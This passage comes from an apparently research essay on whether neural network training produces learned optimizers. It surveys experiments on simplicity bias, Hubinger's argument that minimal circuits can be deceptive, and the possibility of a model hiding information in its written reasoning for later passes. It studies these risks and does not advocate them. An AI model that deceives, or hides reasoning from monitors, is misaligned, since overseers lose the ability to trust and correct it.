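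With a single weight w and a loss of w², the settings whose loss is within c of the minimum run from −√c to √c, so their length is 2√c and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, so the length is 2c^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. For c = 0.0001, the two lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, each weight that affects the loss adds 1/2 to λ and the others add nothing, so λ is roughly half the number of weights that must be set correctly.

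Suppose one solution is simple, with L = 0.11 and λ = 5, and another is slightly more accurate but more complex, with L = 0.10 and λ = 20.

| Examples (n) | F, simple solution | F, complex solution | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 144.5 | 238.2 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 1,146.1 | 1,184.2 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 11,057.6 | 10,230.3 | Complex |

The simple solution is favored until n reaches about 14,400. Beyond that, the complex one is favored by a growing margin, because its advantage in fit grows in proportion to n while its penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n. If the two solutions had the same loss, the simple one would be favored at every size in the table, by a margin that increased with n.

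This has some bearing on Hubinger's claim that more training selects harder for simplicity. In the formula, n counts examples rather than training steps. More data strengthens the preference for simplicity only among solutions that fit equally well. Otherwise, it makes a better fit more likely to outweigh added complexity. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, and λ depends on how the architecture turns weights into functions, so it need not match program length.

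More importantly, it describes Bayesian sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives conditions under which gradient descent would also sample this way. The noise from random batches would have to be equally strong in every direction, stay constant as the weights move and have the right overall size. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample this way. They endorse a weaker hypothesis that the chance of ending in a low-loss region depends on the region's volume, though training may be more likely to reach some points within a region than others. This hypothesis is a version of as-if selection and needs to be tested experimentally.

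### Comparing training with random draws

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary kind that uses random batches.) They used 10,000 images to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They did this a million times from different random starts, stopping each run once the network labeled every training image correctly. They recorded how each trained network labeled 100 new images and treated that list of labels as the function it had learned. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible lists.

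For comparison, they needed to know how often random weights that fit the training images would produce each list. Sampling such weights directly is infeasible, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process instead. This statistical model matches a random network exactly only if the network's layers are infinitely wide.

The two methods had 913 lists in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of lists made up 90% of each sample. A list's frequency in one sample was usually within a factor of ten of its frequency in the other. The trained networks made slightly more errors on the new images, averaging 1.88% against 1.61% for the randomly drawn networks.

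Mingard and colleagues also tried the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent in the limit of infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. Even with ten million samples, it produced the lists found by only 65.8% of the training runs. In this case, an idealized account of the steps predicted the outcome less well than a model that ignored them. The match between training and random draws also held for other optimizers, for networks that process images or text differently, and for film reviews and pictures of clothing, though it was less close in some cases.

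This is strong evidence for as-if selection, but it covers only the labels that networks give to 100 images. Two networks that give the same 100 labels count as the same function, even if they differ on other images or use different algorithms. Premise 1 is about algorithms, and this experiment would not distinguish a network that searches from a network of rules of thumb if both gave the same labels.

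In a follow-up, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues used functions that turn a short string of bits into one bit, which are few enough to study in detail. They varied the architecture's bias by changing the scale of the random weights, and found that they could predict what gradient descent would learn by combining this bias with how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The parody relies on the number of functions growing exponentially with complexity, but they concluded that the bias towards simple functions roughly cancels this growth.

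In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues avoided the Gaussian approximation by drawing networks at random. Their method, "guess and check", picks every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeats until the network classifies every training image correctly. The number of tries needed rises exponentially with the number of training images. A classifier that guessed at random between two classes would label all 32 images correctly about once in four billion tries, so they used between 2 and 32 training images and a small image network, LeNet.

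The guessed networks generalized about as well as the trained ones, and much better than a linear classifier. But the comparison included only networks with a similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent would do much better in the comparison without this restriction, because most of the guessed networks have a higher loss. On larger training sets, they tested methods that improve a network by trial and error instead of following the gradient. The resulting networks also generalized similarly, but these methods take small steps from an existing network, so their success doesn't directly support an explanation in terms of volume.

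Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that random initial weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a trained language model with 31 million weights, at one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits of optimization. They move away from the trained network's weights in random directions, measure how far they can go before the output changes by a set amount, and use these distances to calculate the volume of the region where the network behaves almost the same. The simplest version of this method underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, so they use information from the optimizer to sample the flatter directions more often.

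In experiments, this volume shrank as a language model trained, and networks that overfit occupied smaller volumes than networks that generalized. We would expect both results if simpler networks occupy larger volumes. But the results only compare the sizes of regions, and as-if selection also requires training to reach each region roughly in proportion to its size.

### Where gradient descent does better than volume

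The most serious challenge to as-if selection concerns the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used for gradient descent. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison of trained and guessed networks, with 2,000 networks per method, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessed networks 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that programmers normally use, trained networks averaged 96.3%. Guessed networks did not improve, because shrinking all the weights in a layer of this kind of network doesn't change its classifications.

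The original match was therefore largely an accident. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradient is then tiny too, and training practically stops.

Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from the guessed networks, which already fitted every training image. In almost all cases it improved them, and they ended up much like networks trained from an ordinary start. So the result hardly depended on the starting point, and we could have predicted it without following the steps. But a prediction based on volume would have been wrong, because gradient descent consistently reached networks that make up a small part of those that fit. These networks share a large margin, meaning that the decision boundary lies far from the images. At least here, a prediction that ignores the path has to include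 the optimizer's bias as well as the architecture's.

The two biases also respond differently to the size of the network. When Peleg and Hein made their networks wider, trained networks generalized better while guessed ones stayed about the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessed networks also improve with width, but Peleg and Hein found that this result reversed when they adjusted the loss for the size of the weights in a different way. Extra layers made guessed networks worse and trained ones either worse or no better, which suggests that the architecture causes this effect.

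*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies the same question mathematically for matrix factorization, where the task is to fill in a table of numbers by multiplying smaller tables together. It proves that guess and check generalizes worse as width increases, and that gradient descent eventually does better. But it proves that guess and check improves with depth, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed. Madhow and Wang's guarantee weakens as width or depth grows, though it is only an upper limit on the error. I don't expect a general rule about depth to come out of this.

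All the experiments with real guessed networks use at most a few dozen examples, and Peleg and Hein's use no more than 32. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000, but had to replace the guessed networks with an approximation. Both may be right, with volume explaining why training avoids nearly all of the 10^30 lists and the optimizer explaining which of the remaining few it prefers. The optimizer's preference could matter more for mesa-optimization, because the remaining few may include both an inner search and a good set of rules of thumb.

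### Runs that end differently

If two runs with the same data and architecture can learn different algorithms, then we cannot predict from scores and simplicity alone which one a particular run will learn. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the small final part that produces the answer, and in how the data was divided into batches.

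On new examples from MNLI, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs that share their words but differ in meaning. "The doctor visited the lawyer", for example, does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

The models had apparently learned different methods. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the better ones used syntax and the others mostly checked which words appeared. The paper also reports that Juneja and colleagues found the two groups in separate basins of the loss, with a region of higher loss between them. This resembles the curve with two valleys, except that the valleys here contain recognizably different algorithms with nearly the same loss.

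The search reading predicts a single winner, so these runs count against it. They don't refute as-if selection, because random draws vary too. Mingard and colleagues' million runs also produced many different functions, and the evidence for volume was that the frequencies matched. The equivalent test for BERT would compare the share of runs in each basin with the basin's volume, counting only settings near the pretrained weights because fine-tuning usually stays close to them.

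Some of the measured variation between training runs comes from the particular examples in the test set rather than from differences in model quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs really did differ in quality.

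Fine-tuning on a small dataset may also be an unusually unstable case. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 language models from scratch and added them to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, here the starting weights and the order of the data.) Training went much the same way across seeds, apart from a few outliers, which is some evidence for low path dependence in pretraining. However, BERT's runs also looked alike until McCoy and colleagues tested them on sentences designed to distinguish between two methods, so agreement on standard tests can't rule out a similar split in these models.

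In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger considered low and high path dependence separately because it was unclear which would apply to advanced systems. If path dependence is low, training runs converge on much the same kind of model whatever happens early on, so we can compare the possible final models and ask which one the biases of training favor. If it is high, early differences persist, and we have to work out which abilities and goals a model acquires first and what gradient descent would do with them next.

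In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith similarly distinguished arguments about the path training takes from arguments about the final model's properties. Counting and simplicity arguments are of the second kind, and Carlsmith acknowledged that they ignore the path. The compression argument for mesa-optimizers also ignores it, so it can be no more reliable than the assumption that path dependence is low, or at least that we can predict how often training produces each outcome from volume and the optimizer's known biases.

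Path dependence may also vary with what is being predicted. The random seed hardly affects whether a network learns to classify digits correctly, but it greatly affects whether BERT learns syntax. This seems to be because the training data strongly penalizes failing to recognize digits but hardly penalizes matching words instead of using syntax. If an inner search and a set of rules of thumb score about equally well in training, which of them a network learns would depend more on the seed, as with BERT.

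### Choosing among runs

When training runs give different results, developers can train several models and keep the best. This is selection in Demski's sense because it compares complete models and discards the rest, even if each model was produced by small local steps. So one part of how developers produce AI systems is literally a search over algorithms.

Choosing among training runs supplies only a small part of the optimization. Picking the best of k runs adds at most log₂ k bits, which is about 3.6 bits for 12 runs with different seeds and about 10 for 1,000. Each extra bit requires twice as many runs, and therefore twice the compute. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M was 1.2 billion bits, nearly all of which must come from gradient descent. Developers can also choose among architectures, datasets and intermediate versions of a model, and carry the best ones over to their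 next system, so these bits add up over time. But they can only choose among models that gradient descent has already reached, so if it can't reach a model with an inner search, picking the best of 12 runs won't produce one.

The choice also depends on what developers measure. Keeping the best 15% of runs on one set of examples amounts to 2.7 bits of selection, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that, for the smaller BERT model on paraphrases, those runs were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on another set. The MNLI scores of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models spanned 1.2 points, and someone choosing among the models by those scores alone could not have told which had learned syntax.

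## Whether a bias towards simplicity favours inner search

Suppose training does act as if it picked a network from all those that score well. Whether it would pick an inner search then depends on what kind of simplicity it favors (premise 2) and whether searches are simple in that sense (premise 3). Researchers use "simple" for at least four properties, and an algorithm can have one without the others.

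### Four kinds of simplicity

The compression argument is about description length, which ignores running time, so a short program can be very slow. Vendrov gives the example of bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items. If we measured simplicity by the number of computing steps, bogosort would be one of the most complicated ways to sort a list.

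Another measure is the size of the weights, usually the sum of their squares. Many developers use weight decay, which favors small weights directly by shrinking every weight a little at each training step. But small weights don't always have a short description. A million weights that all equal 1 are easy to describe, and their squares add up to a million. If each weight is 0.1 or −0.1 in a random pattern, the description takes a million bits, but the squares add up to only 10,000.

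The fourth measure is parameter volume, which is the one that matters if as-if selection is right.

An ordinary network's fixed number of layers limits how many computing steps an algorithm can take, but training doesn't reward the algorithm for using fewer. Gradient descent doesn't measure program length either. If training favors short programs, it must be because they tend to have small weights or occupy large volumes of parameter space, or because some other bias happens to favor them.

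In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vladimir Nesov argued that behaviors with short descriptions fill more of the space of weights. Vendrov disagreed, giving the counterexample of a network that consists of a single square matrix of weights. Each matrix computes a different function, so in general no description of the behavior is shorter than the matrix. A few special matrices have simpler behavior that takes up more volume, but a random draw almost never produces one.

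Vendrov also doubted the volume argument because large models can't be compressed much. He expected that, if the argument were true, researchers could shrink GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10 to 100, but they managed only about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied, in the comments on a later essay, that a network with half its directions in weight space free would occupy a very large region. The free directions also needn't line up with individual weights, so it might not be possible to delete any weights. I think Bushnaq's reply works, because each free direction multiplies the volume. Even if only one direction in a thousand were free, GPT-3 would have 175 million of them.

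Bushnaq also had unfinished mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be roughly equivalent. In this mathematics, the width of a low-loss region depends on how many independent features the network computes and how large those features are, so a network with fewer features sits in a wider region. Bushnaq wasn't sure this corresponded to program length. Vendrov said an equivalence between small weights and short descriptions would be a crux for him.

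Inner searches might not have large volumes even if short programs do. Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, asked whether some general principle makes general-purpose searches dominate Bayesian sampling. Under the free-energy formula, for this to happen, a search would need a smaller learning coefficient λ than any set of rules of thumb that fits the data equally well.

### Counting out coins

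The same algorithms can rank quite differently by description length and by number of computing steps. For example, suppose a machine has to pay any amount from 1 to 999 cents in as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 10 and 25 cents. Always taking the largest coin that fits doesn't work, because it pays 30 cents with one 25 and five 1s when three 10s would do.

A lookup table stores the answer for every amount. No answer needs more than 39 of the 25s or four of the 10s, so each fits in 9 bits. A tree search branches on the number of 25s and then on the number of 10s, makes up the rest with 1s, and returns the payment with the fewest coins. The search takes about 75 characters of Python, at 8 bits each.

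The machine could also use a few rules of thumb. It takes as many 25s as fit, then puts one back (if it took any) when the last digit of the remaining amount is 5 or more. Then it takes as many 10s as fit and pays the rest in 1s. These rules always give the fewest coins and take about 45 characters to write.

| Method | Description length | Work for 999 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | about 9,000 bits | 1 lookup |
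| Tree search | about 600 bits | 2,060 payments compared |
| Rules of thumb | about 350 bits | about 10 operations |

As in the maze example, the search is much shorter than the table, but the rules are shorter than the search and run far faster. Premise 3 fails for this task because the coins have a regularity that a few rules can capture.

Now suppose the two larger coins can have any two different values from 2 to 50, and the machine receives these values along with the amount. There are 1,176 pairs of values, so a full table would take about 17.6 million bits. The rules above only work for 10 and 25, and a similar set for every pair would take about 410,000 bits. The search can handle every pair by replacing 10 and 25 with the values it receives, so it stays well under 1,000 bits. Unless one short rule covers all the pairs, the search is by far the shortest method. It is still slow. With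 coins worth 2 and 3, it compares 83,667 ways of paying 999 cents.

### Vendrov's objection

Vendrov argues that programmers look for a short program that solves the problem exactly, because their time usually costs more than a computer's. With no limit on computation, that program is usually a search with a simple objective. Training a network instead looks for the weights that give the best approximate answer within a fixed amount of computation. In Vendrov's illustration, one pass through the network allows 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

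Operations and memory that the network uses for searching are unavailable for other computation. The network has 5 billion operations in total. If it compares 1,000 candidate moves in a game, it can use at most 5 million operations and 100 bytes of memory on each, whereas a network that doesn't search can use all 5 billion operations to recognize a good move. The search must also finish within 50 steps. A network can evaluate independent candidates in parallel, but to look ten moves ahead it has only five steps for each move. Searching is worthwhile only if comparing many crude evaluations gives a better answer than one thorough evaluation.

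The compression argument could still hold if training favored short programs strongly enough to outweigh the loss in performance. Vendrov thinks gradient descent doesn't favor them nearly enough, if at all, so the result may well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". One example is AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II at a very high level. Vendrov thinks it very probably doesn't compare many possibilities before it acts. By contrast, AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, has a hand-coded search and considers tens of thousands of positions before each move.

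This is a good argument that search has a disadvantage, but it doesn't measure how that disadvantage compares with the bias towards simplicity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a strong bias towards simple functions rather than simple algorithms, and all three ways of counting out coins compute the same function.

Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as reinforcement learning in randomized mazes. Rules of thumb don't help much there, so search is at little or no disadvantage, and the bias towards simplicity could determine whether training produces it. The machine whose coins keep changing seems to be a similar case. This exception covers much of what Hubinger and colleagues meant by a varied environment, but only if the environment has no regularities that rules of thumb could use, and real tasks are usually both varied and regular.

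The objection also applies only to search. Training might select for control, for example in a network that acts to reduce the difference between its situation and a target it represents internally, as a thermostat does. Such a network would have something like a goal, but it wouldn't be a mesa-optimizer because it doesn't compare candidates. Vendrov suspects that a control system is less likely than an equally capable search system to fail catastrophically in new situations, but says that either could be lethal if capable enough.

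### Wentworth's reply

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) replied that people who expect search to require too much computation are usually imagining the crudest kind, which generates whole plans and throws out the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead notices that they have little free time but many stores to choose from, so they first pick a time and then a store near wherever they will be. Ten choices with ten options each make ten billion possible plans, but if the choices can be made separately, there are only 100 options to consider.

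A general-purpose search still needs rules of thumb, and Wentworth argues that it can produce them by a general method. One such method is to drop most of a problem's constraints and solve what remains. In a maze without walls, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line, and the length of that line is a guide to which squares to explore first in the real maze. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, uses guides of this kind. To find an exit 50 squares straight ahead on an open grid, a search that spreads out evenly covers about 5,000 squares, while A* with this guide explores about 50.

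The heuristics that guide a search tend to depend on the environment but not on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps in finding a route between almost any two cities. A search can also call itself to solve part of a problem. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may go through Sacramento, and the same procedure can find the way to Sacramento if given that destination. Wentworth argues that a bias towards compactness would favor one procedure that accepts many goals over a separate procedure for each, because the general one needs fewer weights.

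Thane Ruthenis added in a comment that the world pushes agents to search, since they often face problems whose answers they can't have memorized. Training has a similar effect when it rarely repeats an example. This reason doesn't depend on premise 2, because a network that can't solve new problems scores worse on them. Wentworth agreed that his essay had left this reason out.

Vendrov conceded that general methods for producing rules of thumb are a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation it requires. He thought the argument from search that calls itself was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which can run the same weights again on their own results. Most language models are transformers, which pass each input through their layers once. Vendrov still rejected the compression argument because he believed training favors small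 weights rather than short programs.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as "search". Vendrov judges how search-like a process is by the number of candidates it evaluates. Wentworth calls a process search if it can take any of a wide range of goals and return a good plan for achieving it. Both count gradient descent as search, but they disagree about a person who considers a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on analogies and subproblems. Wentworth considers this a clear case of search, while Vendrov calls it "not very search-like".

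Vendrov also complained that Wentworth's definition would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, a method that solves sets of linear equations directly without trying any candidate solutions. *Searching for Search*, an essay from later in 2022, raises the more basic difficulties that the space of search algorithms is much larger than the familiar examples suggest and that it isn't clear what search is.

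Whether a network represents an objective and uses it to choose matters more to the argument about mesa-optimizers than how many candidates it considers. Vendrov's point about how much computation search needs is strong against a network that compares millions of whole plans in one pass, but much weaker against one that compares a few good ones. However, a network could use an objective to compare a few moves without being able to accept any other objective, so evidence of inner search wouldn't show that it has the general procedure Wentworth describes.

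### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge drew a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer works out a good answer to each new problem as it arises, as a chess program does when it plays out possible continuations. An amortized optimizer has learned from many past solutions how to go straight from a problem to an answer. It is called amortized because the large initial computation is spread over many uses. Suppose training takes 10^15 operations, after which the network needs a million operations per problem, while a direct search needs a billion. After about a million problems, the network will have used less computation in total.

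With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best answer, while an amortized optimizer only gets better at predicting the answer from the solutions in its training data. Many systems combine the two methods, including the chess and Go programs with hand-coded searches. People seem to do so as well, mostly acting on habit but able to plan when a problem is new and important enough.

Nearly all of machine learning is amortized in this sense. The question about mesa-optimizers is whether a network that learns to go straight from problems to answers will develop a direct optimizer inside it, because direct optimization is the best way to solve some problems. Millidge thought a network's architecture was the main constraint. A direct optimizer usually needs many repetitions and branches, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers and no loop.

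This makes a powerful inner search harder but doesn't rule it out. Millidge mentioned findings that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input, possibly by running something like gradient descent in their layers. Fifty layers could hold several rounds of a simple procedure. In the comments on his own essay, Vendrov thought that even five steps of gradient descent inside a network would contribute only a tiny part of the optimization, compared with whatever set up the starting point and the error to reduce. Even if he is right, a network could still contain an inner search that does very little.

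### Can the smallest circuit be an optimizer?

If limited computation discourages inner search, a strong enough penalty on computation might prevent it. Paul Christiano considered a version of this idea in *Open question* (2018), where he asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a "daemon", an older name for a learned optimizer. Here the daemon would do its task well only because this serves some other goal. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit can't be a daemon. If part of a circuit works out whether to do the task well and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just do the task.

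He could not prove this, because the reasoning might be encrypted or too entangled with the rest of the circuit for any efficient method to find and remove it. The argument also applies only to ordinary problems. If the task is to simulate any computer program, even the smallest circuit for it will run an optimizer when given a program that pursues goals.

Wei Dai pointed out a different way a small circuit might contain an optimizer. Evolution made people want tasty food and friends, rather than only to pass on their genes, because working everything out from that one goal would take too much computation. The smallest circuit that did as well as people might also pursue such subgoals directly, and keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and said that his intuition plausibly applied only to optimizers that treat the task as a means to something else.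 A penalty on computation could therefore discourage long chains of reasoning and still favor an optimizer that pursues a convenient substitute for the intended goal.

Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit can be deceptive, meaning roughly that it does well on its task but fails harmfully in other situations. He assumed that for some natural set of tasks, the smallest circuit that solves them all works by learning, using the data it receives to search for a good policy and then running that policy. This could be true of tasks like classifying an image given a set of labeled examples. He also assumed that the policy it finds is deceptive on at least one of these tasks.

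The proof combines the tasks into one large task, whose starting situation determines which of the original tasks the circuit must solve. No original task leads to another, and the score is the average over all of them. A circuit does well on the large task exactly when it does well on the original set, so the smallest circuit that does well is the same for both. That circuit still finds the deceptive policy whenever it is given the bad case.

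A commenter noted that the proof never uses the definition of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit searches. The same steps would work for any property of the circuit's behavior. The proof shows that a question about a set of tasks is equivalent to a question about a single task, and the conclusion about deception depends entirely on the two assumptions.

Another commenter doubted the assumption about learning. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write down the solution, but the smallest circuit could contain the solution without having to find it. Hubinger answered that a stored solution is smaller for a few tasks but grows with every task added, while a learning algorithm doesn't. A circuit needs gates for every entry in a table, even though each question uses only one entry. The commenter still expected a combination of very good rules of thumb to be smaller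 than a learning algorithm. This is the same disagreement as with the coins, where the answer depended on whether the two larger coins had fixed values.

Hubinger's assumption about learning also conflicts with a conjecture he and his co-authors made earlier in 2019, that the smallest circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. A circuit that searches for a policy and then runs it is doing inner search. A later commenter under *Open question* accepts Hubinger's argument as a "reasonably convincing negative answer" but still sees some hope in penalizing computation. The penalty makes the whole circuit small, but the fastest way to find a policy won't generally find the fastest policy. The commenter suggests trying to make the inner search apply the same penalty to the policies it finds.

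This question concerns an idealized extreme, and Christiano thought it mattered little in itself because almost every realistic learning method is strongly biased towards simplicity. But it does show that we cannot safely infer that training won't produce optimizers from the fact that it penalizes computation, even when the penalty is as strong as possible.

### Evolution, breeding and the genome

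Human evolution is the usual evidence that an optimization process can produce another optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues present it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but don't expect it to hold up to intense scrutiny. Evolution has no foresight and works by small changes, so it resembles gradient descent more than a search through all possible programs does. People can clearly compare plans, and they often pursue goals other than passing on their genes.

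The main reason to doubt the analogy between evolution and gradient descent is the information funnel, or genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about three billion letters of 2 bits each, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and listing them at even one bit each would take more than 16,000 times that capacity. The genome therefore has to describe the brain compactly, whereas gradient descent sets every weight of a network directly. For a network with 175 billion weights of 16 bits each, that is 2.8 trillion bits.

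If the bottleneck is what made evolution favor search, human brains support premise 2 for evolution but not for gradient descent. Vendrov draws this conclusion but adds that future training methods might have a bottleneck too, for example if developers spread training across many computers with slow connections between them.

A commenter replied that people would hardly have been so successful without search, and that anyone who disagrees should describe an algorithm that is as capable as a person but doesn't search. On this view, the bottleneck matters less because evolution would have favored search anyway because it is useful. Vendrov answered that humans outdid other species mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge and cooperate on a large scale. Both could be true, since culture may explain why people did better than chimpanzees even if planning is useful to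 both.

A recent essay that reports Yudkowsky and Soares's use of natural selection proposes selective breeding as a better comparison. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and where they live, much as developers choose the data and the rewards. Natural selection shaped wolves to survive in the wild, but breeders shaped dogs to live with people, and most dogs are fairly safe company. The essay adds that gradient descent is more precise than breeding because it adjusts each weight in response to each example and doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation. Gradient descent can also produce a network that represents a complicated idea, such as what people want from a companion animal, which no genome does.

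Selective breeding is the better analogy for understanding who chooses the objective. It doesn't help much with whether training favors inner search, because a breeder can change a dog's brain only through its genome, which is still a bottleneck. Learning within a lifetime is closer to gradient descent in this respect, since it changes the brain's connections directly. If people mostly learn to plan as they grow up, human planning is evidence that a process without this bottleneck can produce search, but if the ability is mostly inherited, it is evidence about evolution. The analogy doesn't establish which is true, and a brain that learns to plan may still depend on an inherited structure that makes this easy.

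### Reasoning in writing

Vendrov's objection assumes that the network must answer after a single pass. A language model that reasons in writing makes one pass for each word or part of a word, and each pass takes everything the model has written so far as input. At Vendrov's figures of 50 steps and 5 billion operations per pass, 10,000 passes allow 500,000 steps in sequence and 50 trillion operations. A model that compared 1,000 candidates could use 50 billion operations on each, ten times the number available for the whole problem in a single pass.

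The words a model writes also act as its memory. A transformer can reuse some of its earlier internal results, but a result from its last layer can affect the first layer of a later pass only through the word the model wrote. If the model chooses from 100,000 possible words and word parts, each choice carries at most about 17 bits. The model can still use this channel to note that one approach failed and then try another.

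Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes a separate route to mesa-optimization, in which an optimizer might form across many passes even if no single pass could contain it, perhaps by hiding information in the text for later passes to use. Millidge thought this would probably be hard to learn from ordinary text prediction, but noted that a scratchpad is meant to let a model pass information along. The essay describes step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimization.

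Since then, developers have trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. On a hard mathematics problem, such a model may try one method, find a mistake, go back and try another. If its answer depends on comparing these attempts, this is inner search by the definition used here, spread over many passes. Writing out the reasoning also weakens the limit that Vendrov placed on Wentworth's argument, because a model that reads its own text can apply the same weights to a subproblem and then return to the main problem, much as a recurrent network can.

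Written reasoning removes much of the objection about fixed computation, but it doesn't restore the compression argument. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so a model will learn to search in writing if this helps it get more of them, whether or not search is a compact algorithm. This reason to expect search is closer to Ruthenis's point about new problems than to premise 2. If developers penalize long answers, a model trained on many similar problems may still do better by answering without search.

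The text isn't conclusive evidence of search either. Training data contains many examples of people trying something, noticing an error and starting again, so a model could imitate this pattern after it has already settled on an answer. To find out whether the alternatives affected the answer, researchers would have to change or remove them and see whether the answer changes.

Models can also write and run computer programs, which avoids the limits of the network. Vendrov suggested in 2022 that an AI that writes code might be more dangerous in practice than an agent trained from start to finish by gradient descent, because its code, like that of human programmers, would tend to use explicit search with a simple objective. A model asked to count out coins of changing values could write the 600-bit search in one line, and the computer would compare all 83,667 payments in a fraction of a second.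 The search would then be in the program, where anyone could read its objective.

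## Whether small steps can reach a learned optimizer

Training might never find an inner search, even if that search is the best and most compact way to do a task. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. Premise 4 holds almost automatically on the search reading, because a search over all algorithms can go straight to the best one, but it is the premise most likely to fail on the local reading.

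### Wolves with sniper rifles

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gave a version of the objection in an online discussion about whether agents trained on a reward come to care about it. He imagined a gunsmith who knows the basics of natural selection but has seen few animals. The gunsmith reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would do far better than other wolves, so wolves will develop sniper rifles given enough time. A rifle would help a wolf, but no series of mutations leads from an ordinary wolf to an armed one, and the gunsmith can't know this without learning some biology.

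Turner concluded that claims of the form "training selects for X" need an explanation of the mechanism, unless X is a trait that already varies. Wolves differ in speed, so some mechanism for changing their speed must exist, and selection can make them faster even if nobody knows what that mechanism is. For inner search, the corresponding question is whether ordinary networks already contain weak or partial versions of it.

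The rifle is an extreme case because a wolf has nothing like a partial rifle for evolution to build on. Small evolutionary changes did produce brains that can plan, but this doesn't show that gradient descent can follow a similar path in a given network.

Turner also argued that reinforcement learning updates a policy only on the actions the policy took. He imagined that AlphaStar could earn a million points of reward through a glitch that takes 300 precise actions. Even if it chose each correct action 90% of the time, it would complete the sequence about once in 53 trillion games. More training may not help, because a policy that settles into strategies that work will try other things less and less. Suppose the chance of finding the glitch starts at one in a million per game and halves every 10,000 games. The chance of ever finding it is about 1.4%, however long training continues.

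This is a strong argument about behavior, but it applies less directly to inner search, which is a computation and not an action. When a good chess move leads to a reward, gradient descent adjusts every weight that could make the move more probable, including the weights in any half-built search. So the policy can learn to search without stumbling on a complete search, as long as it makes some good moves and the half-built search makes those moves slightly more probable.

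### A barrier in the budget model

In the earlier budget model, 500 bits of useless machinery were enough to keep a process that takes only small improving steps from ever building a search. A case with a lower fixed cost helps to show what could remove the barrier. (These numbers are also an illustration and do not come from Hubinger and colleagues.) Suppose that training has 1,000 bits for 50 kinds of task and the machinery takes 200 bits, so f(x) = 200 + x² for any x above zero. The total for each kind of task is 20 bits without a search, and with one it is

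(1000 − 200 − x²)/50 + x = 16 + x − x²/50

| Bits from inner search (x) | Total bits per task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| just above 0 | 16 |
| 4.4 | 20 |
| 10 | 24 |
| 25 | 28.5 |

A strictly local process would again stay at 0, although the best value is x = 25.

More varied tasks lower part of this barrier. With 1,000 kinds of task, the search only has to contribute about 0.2 bits to give a net benefit. However, training still has to build the 200 bits of machinery first, and performance still falls by a fifth while it does.

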